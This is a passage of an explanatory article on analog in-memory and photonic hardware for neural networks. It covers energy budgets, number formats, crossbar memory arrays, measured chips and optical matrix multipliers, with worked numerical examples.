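# Prospects of analog, in-memory and optical computing for neural networks

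## What neural networks compute and where the energy goes

Analog, in-memory and optical computing are attempts to do the arithmetic of artificial neural networks with less energy than ordinary digital chips need. A digital chip stores every number as a string of bits and multiplies with logic gates. An analog chip represents a number as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, an amount of charge or the brightness of a beam, and multiplies by passing that quantity through a device. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) traces more than fifty years of work on optical computers, including a wave of interest in optical neural networks in the 1980s that came to little. Interest returned because neural networks now use so much computing, and because their computation consists mostly of one operation that can tolerate some error.

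### Weights, activations and the multiply-accumulate

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, and its output is an answer, such as a probability for each possible next word. The numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations. Each layer also has its own table of weights, which were set earlier, during training. To compute one output of a layer, the chip multiplies each incoming activation by its corresponding weight and adds up the products. Computing all the layer's outputs this way is called a matrix-vector product, where the matrix is the table of weights and the vector is the list of activations.

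Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its weights are 2 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 3 in the second, and the input activations are 4 and 5. The first output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13, and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. Each of the four weights is multiplied by an activation and the product is added to a running sum, so the layer performs four multiply-accumulates, or MACs. Each MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of eight. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the count for a matrix of N rows and P columns as 2NP.

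After the matrix product, a layer usually applies a simple function to each output, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These steps add little work because their number grows with the number of outputs, not the number of weights. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) ran two small image classifiers partly on a photonic processor, and matrix products made up 97.5% and 99% of the work.

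Language models differ mainly in size. They handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers. According to *What is your GPU waiting for*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, each layer contains, among other things, three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 weights. Each of these matrices takes about 59 million MACs per token, and the 96 across all layers take 5.6 billion.

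### Training, reading the prompt, and decode

Training sets the weights. The computer runs examples forward through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The backward pass needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, one to find the effect of the weights on the error and one to find the effect of the activations. According to How To Scale Your Model, a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and a full training step takes about six. Training also rewrites the weights repeatedly, which is awkward for hardware that stores them in devices that are slow to write.

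Inference means running the finished model, using only forward passes and without changing the weights. For language models it has two phases, which Ma and Patterson (2026) describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* as very different jobs for a chip. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together, much as in training. In the second, decode, it produces its answer one token at a time and must finish each token before starting the next. To avoid recomputing the whole text at each step, the system stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache and reads them back for every new token.

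The two phases differ in how often the chip can use each number it fetches. During prefill, it applies each weight to every token of the prompt, whereas during decode for a single user it applies each weight to one token and then has to go through the entire model again. According to imec, with two bytes per number, multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by one vector takes about one operation per byte fetched, while multiplying it by a second matrix of the same size takes 1,365. Nvidia's B200 processor needs roughly 280 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Operators therefore batch requests so that they can use one pass over the weights for many users. Batching does not increase reuse of the KV cache, because each user has a separate one.

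### Arithmetic against data movement

A digital multiplier uses energy whenever its transistors switch. Moving a number also uses energy, because sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire, which has capacitance. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) starts from the textbook formula for this energy, ½CV² per bit, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Capacitance grows with the length of the wire, so moving a bit farther takes more energy. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, says that nearly all the energy of reading a memory goes into getting the address to the cell and the data back. As Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally has a stake in the debate over digital and analog hardware, but this point is not controversial.

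Most of a large model's weights are stored in memory chips outside the processor, and fetching them takes far more energy than computing with them. For Nvidia's A100, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit matrix operation and about 105 picojoules for each byte from external memory. Lee and Bruck calculate from similar figures that a memory access takes almost a thousand times as much energy as an arithmetic operation, and conclude that data movement threatens to stall progress in AI.

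The ratio is accurate for a chip that fetches a number, uses it once and discards it. Designers of digital accelerators have spent years avoiding that. Google's Tensor Processing Units use a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers in which each unit passes its numbers to its neighbor. Jouppi (2025) reports in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of a computation more than tenfold. Instructions were once another large overhead, but on current Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, now the standard chips for AI) they add about 11%, by Dally's figure, because a single instruction now triggers a small matrix multiplication.

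Dally's breakdown for a research accelerator shows that arithmetic uses most of the energy. On GPUs, memory traffic often uses the most, especially when the chip does little work per byte, according to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025). These findings are compatible because the split depends on how much the chip reuses data, which varies with the workload. Even a good design cannot avoid some data movement. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance* (2025) notes that a MAC unit can keep at most one of its operands in place, so every operation requires it to read or write several numbers, even if only in adjacent registers.

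This limits how much energy any new kind of multiplier can save. If arithmetic takes half of a chip's energy, arithmetic that used no energy would only halve the total. In single-user decode, arithmetic's share is far smaller than half, so a better multiplier would save little energy unless it also removed the need to fetch data from memory.

### Number formats, from 32 bits to 4

The energy per MAC also depends on how many bits each number has. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) works like scientific notation in binary, with one bit for the sign, some for an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest for the digits. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced, keeps the exponent range of FP32 but stores fewer digits. An 8-bit integer (INT8) can take 256 evenly spaced values, and the software keeps a scale factor separately. Four bits allow only 16 values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes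 that workable by attaching a shared 8-bit scale factor to every 16 numbers, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number.

Dally explains that halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication about fourfold, because every bit of one factor must be multiplied by every bit of the other. Older measurements roughly agree. In slides from January 2026, John Hennessy of Stanford reprints a well-known table that lists 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore cuts the energy of multiplication about sixteenfold but that of movement only fourfold, so movement takes an even larger share of the total.

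Short formats work because neural networks tolerate rounding. McMahon notes that they lose little accuracy in inference even with integers of fewer than 8 bits, though training requires more precision. This tolerance makes analog hardware plausible, since analog computers of any kind have difficulty exceeding about 10 bits of effective precision. It also benefits digital hardware, because each bit removed reduces the energy a digital multiplier uses.

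### How to read TOPS/W

Makers usually state efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals trillions of operations per joule. One TOPS/W therefore means one picojoule per operation, or two picojoules per MAC.

Nvidia's H200, no longer the company's newest GPU, is rated at 3,958 TOPS for 8-bit integers with a maximum power of 700 watts (Nvidia, 2023). That is 5.65 TOPS/W, the value that Meyer and colleagues compare with their own photonic processor. Since a MAC counts as two operations, this works out to about 350 femtojoules per MAC.

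The peak figure in the datasheet has a footnote, "With sparsity". Nvidia's recent GPUs can skip multiplications by zero if at most two weights in every group of four are non-zero. The chip then does half the multiplications, but the peak figure includes the skipped ones. For a model without this sparsity, the peak is 1,979 TOPS, or 2.8 TOPS/W and about 710 femtojoules per MAC. These efficiency figures are fairer for most comparisons than the ones with sparsity.

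Even so, this figure is a peak rate divided by a power limit, not a measurement on a working model. In single-user decode, memory bandwidth keeps the chip far below that peak. Nvidia gives the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second. With 8-bit weights, each byte read allows one MAC, which counts as two operations, so the chip can reach at most 9.6 TOPS, about half a percent of its peak.

The 700 watts cover the GPU's own memory as well as its arithmetic, so they are not directly comparable with a figure for a bare array of analog multipliers. According to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the power that language models draw, GPUs typically use more than 60% of a server's energy. The rest goes to processors, memory, fans and other parts.

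### Three ways to do it differently

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, commonly its conductance. The chip applies the activations as voltages. Each cell then passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire, so one array can compute a whole matrix-vector product in a single step. The expected energy savings come from eliminating separate multiplier circuits and from not moving the weights out of memory. These savings depend on the weights fitting into the arrays and staying there.

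Digital in-memory computing puts ordinary logic inside or right beside the memory cells, so data travels a shorter distance. The arithmetic is still digital, so results stay exact. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, doubt that logic on the memory die itself suits language models in data centers. The software would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, and a manufacturing process made for memory yields slow, power-hungry logic. They prefer to put the logic on a separate die close to the memory. The record of one early product is a reason for some caution about efficiency claims. The French company UPMEM reported a twentyfold gain in power efficiency for its memory chips with built-in processors, but Lee and Bruck cite a later evaluation on real UPMEM hardware that found energy savings of 11 to 20% on some database operations and a 58% increase in energy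 use on others.

A photonic processor encodes activations in light, for example as brightness, and sends the light through elements that each let through a fraction set by a weight. A photodetector then adds up the light that arrives. McMahon argues that this could help because of properties such as the bandwidth of optical signals, about 500 terahertz against some 5 gigahertz in electronics, and the little energy that light loses on its way. He rejects the popular explanation that light is fast. A photonic processor also avoids charging long wires inside a large array, but it still has to load the weights from electronic memory whenever they change.

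Both analog in-memory and photonic designs must convert between digital numbers and physical signals, and the converters can use more energy than the multiplications. Designers usually use larger arrays to spread this energy over more multiplications. An n by n array performs n² multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) but needs only about 2n conversions, so a 256 by 256 array performs 65,536 MACs with about 512 conversions.

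### Frontier compute, and what would count as mattering

Frontier compute is the computing used to train and run the most capable AI models. Dally estimates that the computation used to train a leading model grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and roughly 2024, and describes networks that join tens of thousands of GPUs, in some cases hundreds of thousands. A hundred thousand H200 GPUs at full power would draw 70 megawatts, not counting the equipment around them.

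To matter before 2040, analog or optical hardware would have to supply enough of the world's frontier compute that leaving it out would noticeably change the total, measured in operations or megawatts. Analog chips in cameras or hearing aids could sell well and still not count towards this total. Light that only carries data between digital chips, as in the optical switches that connect Google's racks, doesn't count either, because it does no arithmetic. The hardware need not do everything a GPU does. Machines that handled only decode would qualify if companies installed enough of them.

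## How an analog memory array multiplies a matrix

An analog memory array, also called a crossbar, is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. The rows carry activations in and the columns carry results out. Each cell's conductance represents a weight.

### One multiplication in currents

Each cell multiplies the voltage across it by its conductance, which gives the current through it by Ohm's law. The cells in a column feed their currents into a shared wire, where the currents add by Kirchhoff's current law. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i, where V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, and I_j is the current leaving column j. A converter then turns each column current into a digital number.

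About half the weights in a typical network are negative, but a conductance cannot be. Designers therefore give each weight two cells, one for positive values and one for negative values, and subtract the second cell's current from the first's. The small layer from the previous section, with one weight changed, shows how this works. Its weights are now 2 and −1 for the first output and 0 and 3 for the second. The activations are again 4 and 5, so the correct outputs are 3 and 15. In this example, 10 microsiemens (µS) of conductance represents one unit of weight, and 10 millivolts represents one unit of activation.

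| | Output 1, plus | Output 1, minus | Output 2, plus | Output 2, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 4 (40 mV) | 20 µS, 0.8 µA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation 5 (50 mV) | 0 | 10 µS, 0.5 µA | 30 µS, 1.5 µA | 0 |
| Column current | 0.8 µA | 0.5 µA | 1.5 µA | 0 |

One unit of output corresponds to 10 µS times 10 mV, or 0.1 µA. The currents in the first pair of columns differ by 0.3 µA, which represents an output of 3, and those in the second pair differ by 1.5 µA, which represents 15.

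Real cells never switch off completely. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes NeuRRAM, a research chip from Stanford University and partners, and gives the rule used to set each pair of cells. For a weight W, the positive cell gets a conductance of g_max × W/w_max and the negative cell gets −g_max × W/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. Any value below a floor, g_min, is raised to g_min. The floor was 1 µS, and the maximum for image networks was 40 µS. With 1 µS in place of every zero in the table, the outputs become 3.1 and 14.5. The weight of 0 still cancels exactly, but every other weight shrinks slightly in magnitude.

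This leakage also limits how many rows an array can use at once. Lele, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Design Space for the Device-Circuit Codesign of Nonvolatile Memory...*, derive the limit for single-bit cells. If all N active cells in a column are off, their combined leakage must stay below the current of one "on" cell, or the converter cannot distinguish a sum of 0 from a sum of 1. The "off" resistance must therefore be at least N times the "on" resistance. A network that tolerates some errors can exceed this limit, but the limit helps explain why magnetic memory, whose two resistances are close together, trails the other kinds in their survey of chips.

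Chips differ in how they read the result. The 64-core chip that IBM researchers describe in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) feeds each current into an oscillator that runs faster when the current is larger, and digitizes the result from the oscillator's timing. NeuRRAM measures a voltage instead. It leaves the output wire unconnected, so the wire settles at the average of the input voltages, weighted by the conductances of the cells. Digital logic then multiplies this average by the sum of the conductances, which is known in advance. Measuring voltage removes the need for the large transistors that a big column current would require, and lets the chip use all rows and columns at once.

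Pyo (2026) points out in *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* that a crossbar computes only the analog product in one step, although articles on the subject often say this of the whole matrix multiplication. The full operation also includes conversion between digital and analog signals, time for the wires to settle and, for precise numbers, several passes.

### Bits in, slices of weights, and tiles

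The extra passes are needed because many finely spaced analog levels are hard to produce and read. An activation can enter the array as one of many voltages, which requires a digital-to-analog converter on each row. IBM's chip instead applies a fixed voltage for a time proportional to the activation. A third method sends the activation one bit at a time, so the row driver only has to switch on or off.

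In the example, the activations 4 and 5 are 100 and 101 in binary. For the first output, with weights 2 and −1, the array makes three passes:

- The leading bits are both 1, so the column gives 2 − 1 = 1.
- The middle bits are both 0, so it gives 0.
- The last bits are 0 and 1, so it gives −1.

Digital logic then multiplies these results by 4, 2 and 1 and adds them, giving 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. Using simple drivers therefore takes three passes and three conversions instead of one of each. NeuRRAM needs fewer conversions because it does part of this sum in analog. It adds charge to a capacitor once for the lowest bit, twice for the next and four times for the one after that, and converts only the total. It splits activations of more than four bits into two parts and combines the results digitally.

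Weights can be divided in the same way, a technique called bit slicing. The 8-bit weight 179 equals 11 × 16 + 3, so one column can hold the 11 and a neighboring column the 3, and each cell needs only 16 levels instead of 256. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) splits both the weights and the activations into 4-bit halves. Each product then becomes four partial products, which digital logic multiplies by 256, 16, 16 and 1 after conversion. Other designs do this scaling in analog circuits, as in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026).

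Storing one bit per cell makes each cell easy to read, but a weight then takes several cells, and any error in the column for the highest bit is multiplied by that bit's place value. According to Le Gallo and colleagues, some chips of this type are limited to reading as few as four rows at a time for that reason. Chips that store a whole weight as one analog level have read up to 512 rows at once, but with noisier results.

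A matrix larger than the array must be split into tiles that each fit in one array. One of the 4,096 by 14,336 matrices in Llama 3-8B takes 16 × 56 = 896 arrays of 256 by 256 cells. Each output is the sum of 16 partial results, which the chip must convert separately before adding them.

### Phase-change, resistive and flash memory

Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. A pulse of current heats a small region and leaves it partly crystalline and partly disordered, with an intermediate conductance. IBM's chip uses four of these devices per weight, two for each sign. To write a value, it sends a 125-nanosecond pulse, reads the device, adjusts the current and repeats, up to 30 times. The pulses and reads alone can take about 27 microseconds per device, although the chip writes 32 devices in parallel.

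Le Gallo and colleagues compared their chip's measured outputs with those of a digital engine that has 8-bit inputs and outputs. They found the chip's precision equivalent to weights of only between 3 and 4 bits when two devices share a weight, and about 3 bits when one device holds it. The conductances also drift after writing. Each of the chip's 64 cores stores 65,536 weights in 1.39 square millimeters, including converters and logic, or about 21 square micrometers per weight. IBM added the phase-change layers in the wiring levels above the wafers' 14-nanometer transistors.

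Resistive memory has a thin film, commonly hafnium oxide, between two metal electrodes. A voltage pulls oxygen atoms out of place to form a conducting filament through the film, and a voltage in the other direction breaks the filament. The NeuRRAM chip achieved accuracy comparable to software with 4-bit weights, using two cells per weight. Writing was slow because each cell took 8.5 pulses on average, with a read after each pulse. Wan and colleagues estimate 56 microseconds per cell for a version with all the control circuits on the chip. At that rate, writing NeuRRAM's three million cells one at a time would take about three minutes per pass, and Wan and colleagues used three passes because the conductances shift within a second of writing.

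Sadoun and colleagues say metal-oxide resistive memory usually endures a million to a billion write cycles, and the most advanced devices more than a trillion. Yet a 32-megabit resistive memory from 2024, which Lele and colleagues cite, lists an endurance of only 10,000 cycles. Making one durable device in a laboratory is much easier than making millions of cells that all keep working, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a product. Each cell in the 2024 memory, built at 12 nanometers, occupies 0.0249 square micrometers. That is the area for one bit without converters, so it isn't comparable with the 21 square micrometers per weight of IBM's chip, but the gap does suggest that peripheral circuits take most of the space in an analog array.

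Manufacturers have put resistive memory into 12-, 22- and 40-nanometer processes, and phase-change memory into 14- and 40-nanometer ones. Lele and colleagues, at the chip manufacturer TSMC and National Tsing Hua University, say such memories are about twice as dense as SRAM, the standard fast memory on processor chips. They also say that writing usually takes more than a few microseconds and needs higher voltages than logic does, so the chip needs extra circuits to generate them. Pyo warns that the label "CMOS-compatible", which refers to the ordinary process for digital chips, generally means only that the memory layers can be added at a low enough temperature to spare the wiring beneath, not that anyone has shown good yield and uniformity across whole wafers.

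Flash memory stores a weight as electrons trapped on an insulated gate inside a transistor, and the trapped charge changes how well the transistor conducts. One transistor can hold an analog level, so the cells are dense, and the storage industry has decades of experience with setting several levels per cell. But writing forces electrons through an insulator at high voltage, which is slow and gradually damages the insulator, so flash suits weights that rarely change. It also needs special transistors that the newest logic processes lack. Research on flash continues. *A Unified Flash Memory Platform for Mode‐Adaptive and Robust AI Computation*, from July 2026, begins by arguing that most in-memory chips have one fixed balance between accuracy, energy and reliability, while AI workloads need several.

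All three memories keep their contents without power but are slow to write, so they work best when a chip loads a model once and then runs it for a long time.

### SRAM with capacitors

An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of transistors, usually six in all. It switches as fast as the surrounding logic and does not wear out in practice, and every advanced logic process offers it. It loses its contents when the power goes off. The stored weight is exact because it is a digital 0 or 1, and only the addition is analog.

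In early designs, each SRAM cell pulls current from the column, so variation between transistors makes the sum less accurate. The alternative is to add charge instead of current. Each cell uses a simple logic function to multiply its stored bit by an input bit. It then drives one side of a small capacitor to zero volts if the product is 0, or to the full supply voltage if the product is 1. The other sides of all the capacitors in the column connect to a shared wire, and charge spreads along it until its voltage is proportional to the number of ones. For example, if three of the four products in a column are 1 and the supply is 0.8 volts, the wire settles at three quarters of the supply, or 0.6 volts.

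In a design that adds currents, the result depends on exactly how strongly each cell conducts. With capacitors, it depends on the ratio of each capacitance to the total. The transistors only have to switch fully on or off, and small differences between them do not matter once the voltages have settled. Each capacitor is made of metal wires side by side, and its capacitance is set by their shape and spacing, which chip factories control very accurately. Temperature or a slightly thicker insulator changes all the capacitances together, so their ratios stay the same.

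A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a column has 1,152 cells, half of the products are 1, and the capacitors vary randomly by 1%. The typical error in the sum is then about 0.17 counts. If the column instead added currents that varied by 10% from cell to cell, the typical error would be about 2.4 counts before correction. Sadoun and colleagues put the usual spread of resistive devices at 5 to 30%, although carefully rewriting the devices can reduce it.

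In support of this argument, Chen and colleagues report that measured outputs from two earlier capacitor chips closely matched a simulation that included the converters' rounding but no analog noise. The converters, rather than analog noise, therefore limit precision. All three researchers are affiliated with EnCharge AI, which is commercializing this design, so they have an interest in the result. But the physical reasoning is standard, and circuit designers have long relied on metal capacitors for precise converters.

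The design has low density because a multi-bit weight takes several SRAM cells, each with its own logic and capacitor. A recent example uses ten transistors and one capacitor per bit. The transistors are the main problem. The capacitor takes up little silicon area because it can sit above them in the upper metal layers, as EnCharge's chief executive explained in eeNews Europe's *CEO interview charge based in memory compute at Encharge AI*. Le Gallo and colleagues, who favor a competing memory, judge that such arrays can hold at most about 10 megabytes of weights in a reasonable area.

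*The 1000X Play for 2035?*, a set of slides by EnCharge's chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan, describes the company's arrays as "optimized for compute (not for storage)" and states that weights do not stay in them. The chip loads weights from elsewhere, uses them and replaces them, much as a digital matrix unit does. This is possible because the arrays can be written quickly and any number of times, and it would not work with phase-change or resistive cells. The design keeps the saving in arithmetic but loses the other half of the original case for computing in memory, because the weights of any large model still have to be moved into the arrays.

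### Measured macros

Efficiency figures for analog hardware mostly describe a macro, which is one array with its drivers and converters, designed as a block for a larger chip. They leave out the memory that supplies the macro, the network that connects it to others and the digital logic for the rest of the layer. They also tend to be peak figures. Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst (2024), in *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?*, object that such figures assume every cell is in use all the time, which is seldom true of real networks.

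The longest series of capacitor macros comes from Naveen Verma's group at Princeton. In *Fully Row/Column-Parallel In-memory Computing SRAM Macro employing Capacitor-based Mixed-signal Computation*, Lee, Valavi and colleagues (2021) built an array of 1,152 rows and 256 columns. Moving from 1-bit inputs to multi-level drivers for 5-bit inputs raised its energy efficiency 16-fold. Jinseok Lee, Bonan Zhang and Verma followed in 2024 with a more precise version, whose results Chen and colleagues report. A 2024 macro from National Tsing Hua University instead uses compact six-transistor cells and represents sums as time delays. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (December 2025) proposed a 64 by 64 array of the ten-transistor cells mentioned above, which performs 1,024 MACs on 4-bit numbers in one clock cycle. Their efficiency figure is best read as a design figure, not an established measurement, and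 EnCharge's figure comes from its own slides.

The last column of the table converts each figure to 8-bit arithmetic, on the assumption that energy grows with the product of the two bit widths. One 8-bit multiplication then counts as 64 single-bit multiplications.

| Macro | Process | Precision of the figure | TOPS/W as stated | TOPS/W converted to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | 28 nm | 1 bit, normalized | 5,796 | 91 |
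| Lee, Zhang and Verma, 2024 | 28 nm | 1 bit, normalized | 8,161 | 128 |
| National Tsing Hua University, 2024 | 28 nm | 8 bits | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025 (design figure) | 28 nm | 4 bits | 184 | 46 |
| EnCharge, company figure | 16 nm | 8 bits | 150 | 150 |

The stated figures differ by a factor of about 200, and the converted ones by less than 4. Most of the apparent spread therefore comes from differences in what each group counts as an operation. The conversion is only approximate, and Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst (2023) reject bit-normalized figures in *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* because they find that such figures distort comparisons between designs. Chen and colleagues derived the 2024 Princeton macro's figure of 128 TOPS/W for 8-bit numbers by dividing by 64, not by measuring it.

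They compare it with a 2018 digital multiplier, also at 28 nanometers and 0.8 volts, which achieves 5.1 TOPS/W, and calculate an advantage of about 25 times. Using the same generation of process makes this a fair test of the principle, but a weaker guide to current products, because digital logic gains more from newer processes. Houshmand and colleagues found that a smaller process makes analog SRAM macros denser but barely changes their energy efficiency, whereas digital in-memory macros improve on both counts. EnCharge projects 375 TOPS/W on an advanced process in its slides, 2.5 times its 16-nanometer figure, which would clearly depart from the pattern in published macros.

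Other recent macros are hard to rank against these. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) describes a 65-nanometer macro with that efficiency range, built for LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Lele and colleagues list a 22-nanometer resistive-memory macro from 2024 that performs 31.2 trillion floating-point operations per joule. Its 16-megabit capacity is large for an analog macro but very small for a language model.

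### Measured chips

Figures for whole chips are lower and much rarer. NeuRRAM, from 2022, has 48 cores with 256 by 256 resistive cells each and was made in an old 130-nanometer process. It ran four kinds of small network using only measured hardware outputs, without the usual simulation in between, and correctly classified 85.7% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. Wan and colleagues report that its energy multiplied by its delay was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower than in earlier resistive-memory chips. They note that this figure applies to full arrays and excludes the energy for moving intermediate data. A separate programmable chip on the board held the buffers and added the partial sums. In the CIFAR-10 test, the network occupied all 48 cores but filled only 17.6% of their cells on average.

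IBM's phase-change chip, also described in 2022, comes closer to a complete processor, with digital circuits for activation functions and links between cores. The chip measures 12 by 12 millimeters, and its 64 cores hold 4.2 million weights. It reached 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software. Its reported efficiency is 9.76 TOPS/W with 8-bit inputs and outputs.

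The chip reaches that efficiency and that accuracy in different modes. It reaches 9.76 TOPS/W when it handles positive and negative numbers in one pass. However, phase-change devices conduct slightly differently in the two directions, so Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy experiments in a more precise four-pass mode, where the efficiency drops to 2.48 TOPS/W. Both figures cover only the matrix products, with every core busy. For one step of a captioning network with 4.08 million weights, the chip used 5.24 microjoules, including the digital work. Even if that step used every weight in the network, the efficiency would be at most 1.6 TOPS/W. The activations still traveled between layers through a separate chip.

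For comparison, the H200's peak without sparsity is 2.8 TOPS/W, including external memory. The IBM chip was a research prototype on an older process, and its digital circuits used more precision than they needed, so a successor could do considerably better. Still, its accurate mode was no more efficient than the GPU at its peak rate, and storing just one of Llama 3-8B's large matrices would take 14 such chips.

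*Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip*, published in July 2025, describes a 40-nanometer chip from China with the largest recent phase-change array. The chip has 128 megabits of memory, about eight times as many devices as IBM's chip, and a yield of 99.99999%, which would leave only about 13 faulty cells. This is strong evidence that manufacturers can make phase-change arrays at a useful size. The paper also reports 4,180 times the energy efficiency of a GPU on object detection, which is hard to reconcile with IBM's measurements. Even in the fast mode, those are only about 3.5 times the H200's peak. Such a comparison depends heavily on which GPU is used, how busy it was, and how much of the analog system the energy count includes.

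## How light multiplies a matrix, and what photonic processors have measured

Photonic processors use beams of light where analog memory arrays use voltages, but both read out their results in much the same way, by converting currents into digital numbers. Photonic designs differ mainly in what holds the weights and how the beams are combined.

### Interferometer meshes

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a beam into two arms, slightly delays the light in one arm and recombines the two beams. Light that cancels at one output leaves through the other. If the delay shifts the wave by an angle φ, a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the power leaves through one output and sin²(φ/2) through the other. A shift of 60 degrees sends 75% of the power to the first output and 25% to the second.

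One interferometer can therefore act as one weight by dimming one beam. In a mesh, each interferometer instead mixes two beams with amplitudes a and b into two with amplitudes a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ, where θ is half the phase shift. Amplitudes can be negative because shifting a wave by half a cycle flips its sign. A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can perform any mixing of N beams that preserves their total power.

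Most weight matrices don't preserve power, but any matrix can be factored into a rotation, a separate scaling of each channel, and another rotation (the singular value decomposition). The processor therefore needs two meshes with a column of adjustable attenuators between them. For a 64 by 64 matrix, that makes 2 × 2,016 + 64 = 4,096 interferometers, the same as the number of weights. But no interferometer corresponds to a single weight, so changing one weight means recalculating the settings of the whole mesh. Light also crosses about 129 interferometers in a row. If each lost 2% of the light, about 7% would reach the detectors.

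*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, traces modern photonic neural networks to a 2017 demonstration by Shen and colleagues. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the photonic chip company Lightelligence, describes interferometer arrays as the most flexible design, but bulky.

Many silicon chips set the delays with tiny heaters, which draw power for as long as they hold a weight. A 128 by 128 array with heaters of 10 milliwatts each would use 164 watts before doing any arithmetic. The number of heaters and the number of multiplications both grow with the square of the array's width, so a larger array gains little efficiency. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) models an alternative in which a voltage changes the material's optical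 properties and holding a weight takes very little power. In that model, efficiency keeps improving as the array grows.

Programmable meshes are still small. *LightIN* describes a 4 by 4 mesh with 40 programmable units that uses 1.875 picojoules per MAC, or 1.07 TOPS/W, at slightly more than 6 bits of precision.

### Microrings and modulator crossbars

A microring resonator is a small loop of waveguide beside a straight one. Light enters the loop if a whole number of its wavelengths fits around the loop, and otherwise passes by. Heating the ring shifts the wavelength that enters, so the ring can be tuned to divert almost none or almost all of the light at a given wavelength, or any fraction in between. In a weight bank, each activation travels on its own wavelength along a shared waveguide, and each wavelength has its own ring. One detector collects the light that the rings divert, and another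 collects the rest. Subtracting the second detector's current from the first's allows weights to be positive or negative. A ring that diverts 75% of its light represents a weight of +0.5, and one that diverts 25% represents −0.5.

Rings take much less space than interferometers, but they react to small changes in temperature, as Liu and colleagues note. The chip therefore has to keep correcting every ring.

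A modulator crossbar is closer to the memory array of the previous section. It splits each input beam into one copy per column, and a modulator at each crossing dims its copy according to the weight. A photodetector adds up the light in each column. The small layer from before has weights 2 and −1 for the first output, weights 0 and 3 for the second, and activations 4 and 5. Because a modulator can only dim light, the software first divides all weights by the largest, 3. Each column receives 4 microwatts for the first activation and 5 for the second.

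- The plus column of the first output passes two thirds of 4 microwatts, or 2.67.
- Its minus column passes one third of 5 microwatts, or 1.67. The difference is 1.00, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct output, 3.
- The plus column of the second output passes all 5 microwatts, which gives 15.

The source has to supply 36 microwatts for the four columns, and 9.33 microwatts reach the detectors. The modulators absorb the rest, and they absorb a larger share of the light when the weights are smaller.

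Beams of the same wavelength would interfere when they merge, so the detector would not measure the sum of their powers. The Heidelberg processor, which Meyer and colleagues built with nine inputs and three outputs, avoids this by giving different inputs different wavelengths. Its modulators absorb more or less light depending on the voltage across them.

Other designs give up some flexibility. Diffractive networks, which bend light with patterned layers, use very little power once made but suit only one task or a few, according to Liu and colleagues. Optical phase-change cells keep their weights without power, but they switch slowly and wear out, as electronic phase-change cells do.

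### Lenses, and multiplication at the detector

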